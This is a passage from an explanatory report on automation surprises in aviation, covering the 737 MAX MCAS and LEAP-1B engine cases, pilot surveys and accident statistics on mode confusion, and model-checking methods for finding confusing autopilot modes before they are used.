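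Boeing had evidence that the assumption could be wrong. In a 2012 simulator assessment, one test pilot dealt with the runaway in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that the company had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

The simulator result shows that even a test pilot could respond too slowly. An airline pilot who had no reason to expect the failure and did not know about the software could easily take longer. Boeing tested the failure during a demanding turn, however, so other crews may have had more than ten seconds to save the aircraft. The Lion Air pilots kept flying for several minutes after MCAS began to activate.

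In both accidents, the faulty sensor led MCAS to move the stabilizer and also triggered several warnings at once, some of which pointed to other problems and checklists. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how this combination would affect pilots' ability to choose the right procedure. The agency compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which MCAS had also activated. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

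Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation below the hazard level that would have required a backup to the single sensor, partly because it expected pilots to intervene quickly. The engineer who reported the 2012 test had asked whether pilots would react quickly enough if they had training and knowledge of the system. Boeing took away some of that knowledge when it removed MCAS from the manuals, but it still relied on pilots to stop the system.

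### The faulty function and the missing information

Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air Flight 610 crash found that the design and certification of the MCAS software were inadequate and that manuals and training did not mention it, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Their nine contributing factors also included the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that an investigator said the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent.

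When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down, but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The NTSB believed the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures properly.

MCAS's design and Boeing's failure to tell pilots about it caused different kinds of harm. If Boeing had still told pilots nothing but had designed MCAS to compare two sensors and stop when they disagreed, neither false reading would have activated it, and the missing information would probably have done no harm on those flights. If Boeing had instead described MCAS fully but kept the same software, the Lion Air crew would have had a better chance of identifying the problem, but they would still have faced repeated nose-down commands and a confusing set of warnings.

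The Ethiopian accident comes close to the second case. Airlines had received a description of MCAS four months earlier, and the crew used the switches that stop it, but the aircraft still crashed. The defective function was therefore the more important cause of the two accidents. Leaving MCAS out of the manuals removed one of the pilots' defenses, most clearly on the Lion Air flight.

Pilots' union leaders disagreed about how much the omission mattered. AVweb's *UAL Union* reports that the head of United Airlines' pilot union branch said crews did not need to know the details of every automatic system because they already trained for runaway trim. Leaders of two other US pilots' unions told Time that the potential risks should have been in their manuals or training. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight switched off the electric trim and landed safely without having read about MCAS, which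 gives the United official's argument some support, but one recovery does not show that the training was good enough for every crew.

Boeing gave the FAA incomplete information about MCAS, which may have done more damage than leaving the system out of the manuals. Pilots who knew about MCAS could have tried to recover from its bad design, but regulators who understood its new authority and its dependence on one sensor could have required Boeing to change it before the plane carried passengers. After the accidents, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and agreed to put more information about it in the manuals.

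### The load reduction device

The MAX's LEAP-1B engines have another safety feature that Boeing originally left out of the pilots' manuals, called the load reduction device. If a bird strike or broken blade throws the engine's fan badly off balance, the device disconnects the fan from the part that turns it, protecting the engine and aircraft from severe vibration. The device is mechanical, with no software or modes, and it cannot move the flight controls.

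When the device activates, it also lets oil leak into the engine's airflow, upstream of where the aircraft draws air for the cabin and cockpit. EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, describes two incidents on Southwest Airlines flights. In March 2023, after a bird strike on takeoff from Havana, smoke from the right engine entered the cabin. That December, after a bird strike near New Orleans, smoke from the left engine filled the cockpit, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Both aircraft landed safely.

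Mechanics could read about the device in their maintenance manuals. AviationPros' *After 2 Serious 737 Max Engine Incidents at Southwest, Boeing Alerts Pilots* (2024) gives Boeing's reasons for not telling pilots: the device did not affect the aircraft's handling, crews could not control it, and its activation changed no procedures.

Pilots could affect what happened after the device activated, although Boeing was right about the handling and about pilots' lack of direct control over the device. If the damaged engine slows down enough, a valve closes automatically and cuts off the smoke. Otherwise, the crew has to shut off the air from that engine. Three checklists could seem to apply to an engine failure with smoke, but only the one for an engine fire or severe damage would stop the smoke quickly. In February 2024, Boeing told pilots to treat smoke combined with an engine failure as severe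 engine damage. Boeing considered this a clarification of existing training, but the instruction shows that the device's side effects mattered to pilots.

FAA investigators themselves made the comparison with MCAS. In a 2024 memo quoted in AVweb's *Pilots In Dark About Safety System Behind Cabin Smoke Incidents* (2024), they called pilots' lack of knowledge "very concerning". They also recommended that pilots shut off air from at least one engine during takeoff until a software fix was ready. Later that year, the FAA decided that Boeing's interim guidance and the planned fix were enough.

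The load reduction device resembles MCAS only in the missing information. It appears to have worked as designed in both incidents, and the FAA found no evidence that engine symptoms had misled either crew. The device responded to real damage, whereas MCAS commanded a dangerous maneuver in response to false data. But protecting the engine had a harmful side effect that pilots had to manage.

By June 2025, when the NTSB took up the issue, Boeing had added the device to its flight manual and updated its emergency checklists. But after talking to several 737 pilots, the NTSB was concerned that some were still not fully aware of the two incidents, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*. In *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that the FAA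 make sure airlines inform their crews about the hazard and the revised instructions.

The NTSB also asked Boeing and the engine maker, CFM International, to finish software that would close the air valve sooner, and asked US and European regulators to require it. In June 2025, the companies expected to have it ready in early 2026. Broderick reports in *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix* that the FAA plans to mandate the software. The NTSB also wanted regulators to check related engines on the Airbus A320neo and the Chinese-built C919.

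In July 2025, EASA recommended, but did not require, that airlines tell crews which of their aircraft have the device and cover its activation in initial and recurrent training. The training would let pilots practice dealing with the smoke before they encounter it alongside an engine failure close to the ground.

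## How common these events are, and the dispute over their cause

Most automation surprises do no damage, so nobody investigates them, and accident records cannot show how common they are. Researchers have surveyed pilots, collected voluntary incident reports and sent observers on ordinary flights. The resulting figures are hard to compare because each method measures something different.

### Asking pilots

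In 1986 and 1987, Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether the automation still did things that surprised them. About 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it did, according to Sarter and Woods, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. The 55 percent figure does not show how often pilots were surprised, because a pilot surprised once a year and one surprised every week could give the same answer.

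Sarter and Woods put the same statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. About two-thirds of these pilots were still being surprised, and 45 percent did not understand some modes or features. Experience in an earlier computerized cockpit seemed to help, though only 19 pilots had it. Of those 19, 42 percent reported surprises, compared with 72 percent of the others.

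The questionnaire also asked for examples, and pilots sent in 63 reports about vertical navigation, 54 about entering data and 28 about uncommanded mode changes. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. Many of the 54 data-entry reports came from these differences, so the ranking partly reflects one airline's software. Nobody knows how many flights the 28 mode-change reports cover, but if each came from a different pilot, they represent 21 percent of those who replied and only 3 percent of those asked.

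Pilots' answers may also reflect what they have heard from other pilots. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* describes a repeat of Wiener's survey about ten years later, with 562 usable replies from Boeing 757 and 767 pilots. The pattern of answers had hardly changed, even though these pilots had more experience with automation. The researchers then interviewed pilots who were about to start flying the Airbus A320. Those who had never flown an automated airliner expressed the same concerns as those who had.

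The researchers suspected that surveys pick up pilots' shared beliefs as well as their own experiences. They used the interviews to predict whether answers to ten of the survey's statements would cluster around one opinion or split between two, and were right about nine. But they had already seen the survey results, so this was a weaker test than predicting results they had not seen. If they are right about shared beliefs, similar answers ten years apart do not show that surprises were equally common in both periods.

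An Australian government survey of 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region found that pilots can like automation and still be surprised by it. The Flight Safety Foundation published the survey in 1999 together with Wiener's *Transition to Glass*, which followed pilots from their first day of training on an automated aircraft until more than a year after they began flying it.

The best estimate of how often automation surprises occur comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), which surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots. It estimates that each pilot has about three a year, or roughly one every 110 flights at the pilots' median of 28 flights a month.

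De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, report that 90 percent of the surprises in the same survey did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged an aircraft. They expected that about once every three years, each pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report.

The Dutch survey used a broad definition, asking pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One described an aircraft that could turn back toward the start of an approach after the crew programmed a new one. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. An accident investigator would never hear of such an event. The pilots also chose whether to take part, and those with a good story may have been more willing.

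Other surveys use even broader definitions. *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, by Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues, surveyed 92 pilots about abnormal events that startled or surprised them, whether or not automation was involved, so its results cannot be used to update the Dutch rate.

### Reading accident and incident reports

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) gave the FAA the most detailed count based on accident and incident reports. Its members came from regulators, airlines, manufacturers and universities, and included Sarter and Woods. The group classified 26 accidents and 20 major incidents that had occurred worldwide since the FAA's 1996 review, along with 734 voluntary reports from US pilots and controllers. The table shows how often the group found each of five problems.

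| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation did something unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were not following events closely enough to take over | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Displays showed the current state but did not help pilots predict the next one | 27% | 30% | 4% |

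The 46 percent represents 12 accidents. It is a share of the cases the group selected, which involved control of the flight path, not of all airline accidents. The group also relied on investigators' reports, and some investigators examine automation more thoroughly than others.

Inadequate understanding appears in a third of the accidents but in only 5 percent of the voluntary reports. One likely reason is that pilots may not realize they have misunderstood a mode, so they report only what the aircraft did.

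Local changes can also distort voluntary reports. Almost 60 percent of the 734 reports involved an aircraft straying left or right of its route. Many of the reports came from around late 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced new departure routes that crews had trouble flying.

The group's figures for mode selection errors do not agree. In its main text, the group reports them in 27 percent of the accidents, or about seven, while in an appendix it mentions only two. The appendix figure may refer to kinds of error, since two kinds are listed there, but the group does not explain the difference.

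The larger problem is that researchers can't tell whether something makes accidents more likely without knowing how often it happens on flights that end safely. The group had some of this information from trained observers aboard 9,155 ordinary flights. Equipment malfunctions affected about 20 percent of those flights but only 15 percent of the accidents, so finding a malfunction in an accident report is weak evidence that it contributed to the accident. Pilots failed to cross-check each other's actions in almost 60 percent of the accidents, more than twice the rate on ordinary flights, which makes this failure a better candidate for a cause.

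The group found unexpected automation behavior in 46 percent of the accidents but had no matching figure from ordinary flights, so nobody can say whether that rate is high or low.

The group also cited a 2011 Boeing survey of pilots around the world. In their first six months on their current aircraft, 61 percent repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system, and only 25 percent felt that training had prepared them adequately. However, pilots can have difficulty with a task without being surprised by the automation.

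### Setting surprises beside the safety gains

None of these counts shows that automation has made flying more dangerous. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety. A US government and industry program that began in 1998 reported that the fatality rate in US commercial aviation had fallen 83 percent by 2007.

Autopilots and flight management systems account for only part of that fall. The group also listed more reliable engines, better procedures and training, and devices that warn crews of terrain or other aircraft. Protection functions help too, such as the one that limits the angle of attack, which helped when an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River in 2009.

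Nobody has a full count of the accidents that automation prevented, or of the surprises that pilots corrected before they mattered. The group noted that safety data mostly describe things that went wrong. Automation may therefore cause some accidents and prevent many more, but nobody can calculate the balance from the available figures.

### Misuse, too much automation, poor feedback or poor coordination

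People who accept the same accident reports still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that crews misused sound equipment. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 paper by La Burthe that refers to "clear misuse of automation" in crashes of "trouble free aircraft". Wiener's finding that the equipment worked as advertised supports this explanation. So do the voluntary reports, in which most flight management errors began with a wrong entry, and in almost every case the crew had not checked it.

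Supporters of this view can also cite the contribution of human performance to about 70 to 75 percent of aviation mishaps. But an investigator who finds no broken part may attribute a mishap to human performance even if the design made the mistake easy. Observers' notes from ordinary flights also showed that crews who called out and cross-checked modes correctly sometimes still experienced mode confusion.

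Another explanation is that airliners have too much automation. Wiener and Curry doubted in 1980 that automating more functions always makes the whole system safer. Of the accidents the working group reviewed, about 12 percent involved pilots who were reluctant to take over from the automation, and over 60 percent involved errors in manual flying. Almost everyone the group interviewed about the subject worried that manual skills were declining, but few had data to show it.

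The claim that there is too much automation is hard to test because automation includes things as different as terrain warnings and vertical navigation modes, and a pilot could reasonably want more of one and less of the other. Wiener's criticism of "clumsy automation" is more precise. The term means automation that helps most when the crew has little to do and needs the most attention when they are busy. A flight management system that makes cruising easier but needs reprogramming just before landing fits this description, and removing other automation would not fix it.

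Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the problem was inadequate feedback rather than too much automation. A human copilot who had to make larger and larger corrections would probably mention it, but an autopilot might make them without alerting the crew. If Norman is right, designers can keep the automation as long as it gives the crew more feedback. His view has some support, since displays failed to help pilots predict the next state in 27 percent of the accidents the working group studied. But feedback was not enough for the nine 747 pilots who looked at the label for the wrong submode and did nothing.

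Woods and Sarter argue that these accidents are breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the automation, which they treat as a single team, and they reject the choice between human error and over-automation. The crew can act sensibly on what they know while the computer follows its program toward a different goal.

Woods and Sarter developed this view partly from what they call "going sour" accidents, in which a minor event starts a series of misunderstandings that turns a recoverable situation into a dangerous one. Afterward, reviewers can see that all the data were available and wonder how the crew missed them. They can also find many places where a small change, such as moving a display or adding a reminder to a checklist, would have interrupted the sequence. Woods and Sarter think such repairs help a little but leave the underlying complexity in place. They suspected that these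 accidents made up a significant part of the remaining risk in aviation, but said only future data could show whether that part was growing.

A weakness of their explanation is that almost any accident involving a crew and a working autopilot can be called a coordination breakdown, so the term is useful only if it helps predict where breakdowns will happen. The three conditions they identified (uncommanded action, gaps in the mental model and weak feedback) help to some extent with that prediction. Their explanation includes Norman's, since weak feedback is one of the conditions.

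### Explaining an error or renaming it

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 to some of the terms used in this debate, such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness". If a crew fails to notice that their speed is falling, an investigator might call this a loss of situation awareness and then give that loss as the reason they did not notice, which renames the outcome without explaining it. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nobody can prove such a claim wrong, because any crew that misses something important has, by definition, lost awareness of it.

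The working group found reduced situation awareness in 58 percent of the accidents, but it defined that category as cases where reliance on automation had reduced the pilots' awareness and led to incorrect decisions or actions. Putting an accident in the category meant deciding what had caused it, so the 58 percent is not independent evidence that relying on automation causes accidents.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, workload and trust are supported by a large body of experiments, and that researchers can measure them separately from performance. For example, a researcher can freeze a simulator, ask the pilot which mode is active, and check whether the answer predicts what the pilot does next. A pilot with poor awareness can still land safely, so poor awareness is not just another name for a bad result.

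The reply is convincing for experiments in which researchers measure awareness before the error. It does not help when the crew has died and an investigator, with only the wreckage and recordings, has to infer the pilots' awareness from the error itself.

### What would separate the explanations

Sarter and Woods found similar problems among experienced 737-300 pilots and pilots late in their training. This points toward the design as the main cause, since different crews would then have trouble with the same modes. If the main cause were misuse, errors should be concentrated among careless or badly trained crews. However, all of the pilots had the same kind of training to draw on, which could also explain the similarity.

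To test whether too much automation causes these surprises, researchers would have to compare surprises per flight on aircraft with different amounts of automation but equally good displays. To test Norman's explanation, they would change only the display. If pilots then noticed every mode change but still could not predict what the aircraft would do, better feedback would not be enough to prevent surprises.

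De Boer and Dekker attempted a narrower test, using the Dutch survey to compare two models of how surprises arise. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a pilot trusts the automation too much, pays less attention as long as nothing seems wrong, and loses track of the situation. In the sensemaking model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, a pilot keeps fitting new observations into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, and then has to rethink.

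| Question | Overtrust model predicts | Sensemaking model predicts | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce trust? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a reduction above the middle of the scale |
| Who or what revealed it? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot's own observation | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% credited an alert and 5% the other pilot |
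| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% chose a system malfunction, 24% a wrong input and 19% a lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three questions, and that surprises come from complex systems and design choices much more than from poor individual performance. This result agreed with Dekker's earlier criticism of "complacency" as an explanation.

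The pilots' answers about causes depend on how they interpreted the question. Neither model predicts that pilots will blame a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, so most pilots who blamed one must have misunderstood a system that was working. That may be true, but the survey did not test this. Observers on ordinary flights found some kind of equipment malfunction on about one flight in five, so pilots do have real faults to report.

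The percentages also seem to use different bases. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots blamed too much trust 38 times, or 12 percent of the 315 reasons they gave. The 63 percent for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events, and on that basis too much trust comes to 21 percent. If the 19 percent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, as it appears to be, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

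Most pilots (89 percent) said they noticed the surprise themselves, which is puzzling in a cockpit with two pilots. When one pilot notices a problem first and points it out, the other should remember being told. Unless both usually notice at once, about as many pilots should have credited a colleague as credited themselves. Perhaps pilots count a surprise as their own only if they discovered it, or remember their own part better. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that memory and self-esteem could have affected the answers, but consider this explanation far-fetched.

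The finding about trust is harder to dismiss. Most pilots reported that a surprise had not changed their trust, which does not fit a model in which one contradiction can reduce it considerably. But pilots who have about three surprises a year may already have adjusted their trust before the latest one. Measuring trust before and after a pilot's first few surprises on a new aircraft would be a fairer test.

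## Finding mode confusion in a design before it is used

Surveys and accident investigations can identify a confusing mode only after crews have flown with it. Computer scientists have tried to find such modes earlier, while the design can still be changed cheaply. Their main technique is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and reports any that violates a specified condition. Engineers had already used it to find rare faults in computer hardware and communication protocols.

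### Running two machines side by side

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies the technique to pilots' expectations. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes the automation as a state machine, which is a list of possible states and the rules for moving between them. He then writes a second state machine for what an operator might plausibly believe about the automation. A model-checking program runs both machines through the same events in every possible order. If they ever disagree, it prints the events that led to the disagreement, which give the designer a scenario for a possible automation surprise.

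The usual alternative is to have test pilots fly the design in a simulator. A test pilot is a much more realistic stand-in for an airline pilot than a few lines of rules, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. In hardware and protocol design, completely searching a simplified model has generally found more problems than partially searching the real system. Rushby expects the same in cockpits, though he proposes adding model checking to simulator tests rather than replacing them.

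The model has to be simple enough for the program to search completely. For example, a model used to study when an autopilot starts to level off needs to include whether the aircraft is near the selected altitude, but not the altitude itself.

### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned an approach and leveled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute in vertical speed mode. While altitude capture is armed, the autopilot ends the climb at the selected altitude.

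As the aircraft climbed through 4,000 feet, the captain changed to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered ALT CAP, the mode that gradually levels the aircraft off, and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, with nothing armed to end the climb.

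"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude of 5,000 feet. The captain pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded. Controllers normally keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the overshoot used up about half of that margin.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign that a new climb selection would now have no limit was that "ALT" had disappeared from the armed-modes section of the flight mode annunciator.

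### The rules and the condition

Rushby models the autopilot with two variables. `pitch_mode` can be vertical speed, constant airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold, and `capture_armed` can be true or false. A third variable, `ideal_capture`, records whether the pilot believes the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. This pilot thinks that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and that altitude capture controls whether it stops. The pilot also expects capture, once armed, to stay on until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot cancels it.

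| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, constant airspeed or altitude hold (three separate rules) | `pitch_mode` changes to the selected mode | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | `capture_armed` switches between true and false | `ideal_capture` switches too |
| Aircraft comes near the selected altitude | If `capture_armed` is true, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false | None |
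| Aircraft arrives at the selected altitude | If `pitch_mode` is `alt_cap` or `capture_armed` is true, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` and `capture_armed` becomes false | `ideal_capture` becomes false |

The autopilot will end the climb if capture is armed or if it is already leveling the aircraft off. The pilot's belief is therefore correct whenever this condition holds:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

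A simplified mental model meets the condition as long as it correctly predicts whether the aircraft will stop, even if the pilot does not know that ALT CAP exists.

Rushby gave the rules and the condition to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program developed at Stanford University. It took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence of three events that breaks the condition.

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` | Does the condition hold? |
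|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | false | false | Yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | `vert_speed` | true | true | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | `alt_cap` | false | true | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | `vert_speed` | false | true | No |

This is what happened in the simulator. After the second event, the autopilot has already disarmed capture, but the pilot's belief is still correct because the aircraft is leveling off. The belief becomes false only when the pilot makes a selection that was harmless a moment earlier.

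### Each repair exposes another problem

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already analyzed this incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby changed his rules to match and ran the program again.

The original problem was gone, but Murφ found a new one. If the pilot arms capture and then selects altitude hold, the autopilot disarms capture while the pilot still believes it is armed. Suppose a crew climbing to 5,000 feet stops at 3,000 to avoid other traffic. When they select vertical speed to resume the climb, the aircraft will climb through 5,000 feet, just as it did in the simulator. Rushby found the same feature in Leveson and Palmer's own specification, so his translation had not created it.

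Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals and might make the autopilot alternate rapidly between modes. For instance, if a pilot selected vertical speed close to the assigned altitude, capture would still be armed, so the autopilot could go straight back to ALT CAP.

Rushby next made altitude hold suspend capture instead of disarming it, so that capture would work again when the climb resumed. Murφ found a third problem. The pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude and enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. Both `capture_armed` and `ideal_capture` are now false, but the autopilot is still in ALT CAP. The pilot expects to keep climbing, but the aircraft levels off.

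Finally, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. Murφ reported no errors after exploring 7 states and firing the rules 41 times. The model is small enough to check these figures by hand. Three of the pitch modes can occur with capture armed or disarmed, giving six states, and ALT CAP can occur only with capture armed, giving a seventh. Five of the six rules can fire in all seven states, and the capture button rule can fire in six, for a total of 41.

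This last repair works partly by changing the model of the pilot. The rule that ignores the button during ALT CAP also leaves `ideal_capture` unchanged, so the check assumes the pilot knows that pressing the button did nothing. A pilot who did not know this would think they had canceled capture, and the third surprise would return. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues recommend that designers review every ignored command. Rushby acknowledged that the best solution was not obvious and that he did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot.

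### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far, the pilot in the model has had a perfect memory. Rushby added a rule called "whoops" that can reverse `ideal_capture` at any time, to represent a pilot who misremembers whether capture is armed. Murφ then found many violations.

Rushby next imagined a light that is on exactly when capture is armed. Before every action, the pilot looks at the light and corrects `ideal_capture` to match it. Rushby also changed the program from testing the condition after every event to testing it only after the pilot acts, because that is when the pilot needs to predict what the aircraft will do.

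Murφ found no errors with the repaired autopilot. The pilot can still hold a false belief as the aircraft nears its target altitude, but corrects it by reading the light before the next action. An accurate signal therefore lets a forgetful pilot predict the effect of each action as well as one who never forgets.

But the MD-88 already displayed this information, since "ALT" appeared on the annunciator only when capture was armed. The imaginary pilot does better because the model treats reading the light and acting on it as a single step, so nothing can change in between. In the simulator, according to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a step-by-step outline of the incident, the pilot looked at the annunciator and reached for the wheel, and the mode changed before the pilot touched it. People need about a fifth of a second to respond to even a simple signal, so no light could have stopped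 the pilot's hand once it was moving.

Running the light test on the original autopilot would not have caught the captain's error either. The imaginary pilot would see that the light was off in ALT CAP, select vertical speed and correctly expect the climb to continue. In this incident, the change to the mode logic would have helped more than the light. If capture stays armed during ALT CAP, the aircraft will level off at 5,000 feet whether the captain turns the wheel just before or just after the mode change.

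*Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999) also used Murφ to analyze an automation surprise. Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, had reported the MD-88 incident and worked with Leveson on the earlier analysis.

### Searching for risky features

Leveson and Palmer had found the original problem by searching a formal specification for features known to cause confusion, in this case an uncommanded mode change. By Rushby's count, Leveson's list had grown from six features to about 15. An analyst can use such a list without describing what any pilot believes, but it also flags much harmless behavior, since every automatic level-off involves an uncommanded mode change. Rushby's method picks out the changes that lead to a wrong prediction, but its results are only as good as the mental model he gives it.

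The two approaches later became more similar. Rodriguez and colleagues report that Leveson's group concluded from the MD-88 study that they could not identify such errors from the software specification alone. They also needed a simple model of how the operator expects the software to behave, which they took from the pilot's guide. They hoped eventually to write the operator's model first and derive the software, manuals and training from it, reversing the usual order.

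Joshi and colleagues automated much of the search for risky features. They used their tools to try to prove statements they expected to be false, such as that pressing a switch had no side effects, and each failed proof pointed to an exception. They also proved that any two states of their flight guidance system with different modes have different displays. A similar check of the Boeing 737's autothrottle labels would have flagged "RETARD", the label that two modes shared in the Amsterdam accident. Such a proof shows that a pilot could tell the modes apart from the display, but a busy pilot may still miss the difference.

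In *Pilot autopilot interaction*, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann argue that the display and the operator's knowledge together have to match both the machine's behavior and the task. For instance, a simple display may be enough for a pilot who knows the rules behind it, while another pilot would need to see more. They later developed a method for generating a display and the matching manual from a description of the machine.

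### Mode confusion as a broken specification

Rushby left the meaning of mode confusion informal, as most researchers had. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau of the University of Bremen proposed an exact definition based on the principle that "the user must not be surprised". They treat the operator's mental model as a specification that the machine has to meet. The machine must never do anything the mental model rules out, or fail to do something it requires. For example, someone who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and would be surprised if their own phone rang or if nothing happened.

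Computer scientists call this relationship refinement. A trace is a sequence of events a system can go through, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events the system may refuse afterward. System P refines specification S if traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S). Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion as a situation in which the machine, as the operator perceives it, does not refine the operator's mental model in some respect that matters for safety.

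Rushby's condition requires the pilot's belief to match the autopilot's behavior exactly, whereas refinement requires only that the machine never do something the operator thinks is impossible. For example, a person making a phone call does not know whether the line will be busy, but is not surprised by either a ringing tone or a busy tone. An operator can therefore be uncertain about what a machine will do without being confused.

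This makes the definition realistic, but it also makes a vague mental model easy to satisfy. Boeing 737 pilots knew that Speed Trim sometimes moved the stabilizer without a command. If an analyst described the pilots' mental model as "the stabilizer sometimes moves by itself", the movements MCAS commanded on the 737 MAX would satisfy it. To expose MCAS, the analyst would have to specify when Speed Trim acts and how far it moves the stabilizer.

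*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) uses a small example to show why confusion can go unnoticed. A machine has four modes, but the user's mental model has only three. If the user enters *a* four times, the machine outputs x, y, z, x, as expected. If the user enters *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, the mental model again predicts x, y, z, x, but the machine outputs x, y, z, z. The mental model goes wrong at the second input, and the user cannot discover this until the fourth. The Amsterdam crew were in a similar position while the aircraft was still slowing down as they wanted, although the autothrottle was in the wrong mode.

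Bredereke and Lankenau divide mode confusions by cause. The operator may have incorrect knowledge of the machine, fail to observe an event, ignore something that matters for safety, or make a slip of memory or reasoning. A pilot's knowledge may be incorrect because the pilot misunderstood the manual or because the manual left out a function. The formal check fails in the same way in both cases, so someone still has to find out whether the training or the manual was at fault.

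### A wheelchair and its expert user

Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on Rolland, an electric wheelchair with sensors and a computer. The user steers with a joystick, but the computer can brake, steer around an obstacle and then return to the original direction. The mental model came from Lankenau, who had used the wheelchair extensively and seen its source code.

Bredereke and Lankenau found the first problem while writing down what the user could see. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings outward and may come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The computer then switches to obstacle avoidance, and the user doesn't know why. They suggested adding a light to show when this mode is active.

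An automated check found two more problems. One was that the user feels the joystick move at once but may feel the wheelchair respond only later, though this mattered little at the wheelchair's speed of 6 kilometers an hour. The other was a mistake in Lankenau's mental model. He believed the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped, but a user can turn them while it is standing still. Someone who doesn't know this might be unable to turn sharply enough to get around a nearby obstacle.

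They fixed the last problem by correcting Lankenau's mental model rather than changing the wheelchair. After the corrections, the program searched about 100,000 states and found no further mode confusion. This result applies only to one expert's mental model, and only while that model stays the same. Lankenau had read the code and was still wrong about the steering, so ordinary users probably have other false beliefs that this test could not find.

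### Checking a standard for cruise control

Analysts can find some problems without a model of the operator. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, checked the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the car in front. They reasoned that if the standard does not determine which mode comes next, even a driver who has memorized it cannot predict what the car will do.

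To test this, they started two copies of the system in the same mode, gave them the same inputs, and looked for cases where the copies ended up in different modes. They then simulated driving situations in which a driver acts on the wrong mode and corrects the mistake 1.5 seconds later. They counted a case as dangerous if the mistake led to a crash that a driver who knew the mode would have avoided from the same starting conditions.

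| What a driver should be able to rely on | Violations | Dangerous violations |
|---|---|---|
| The standard settles the next mode, given the full state of the car and its surroundings | 46 | 24 |
| Nothing hidden from the driver affects the next mode | 38 | 12 |
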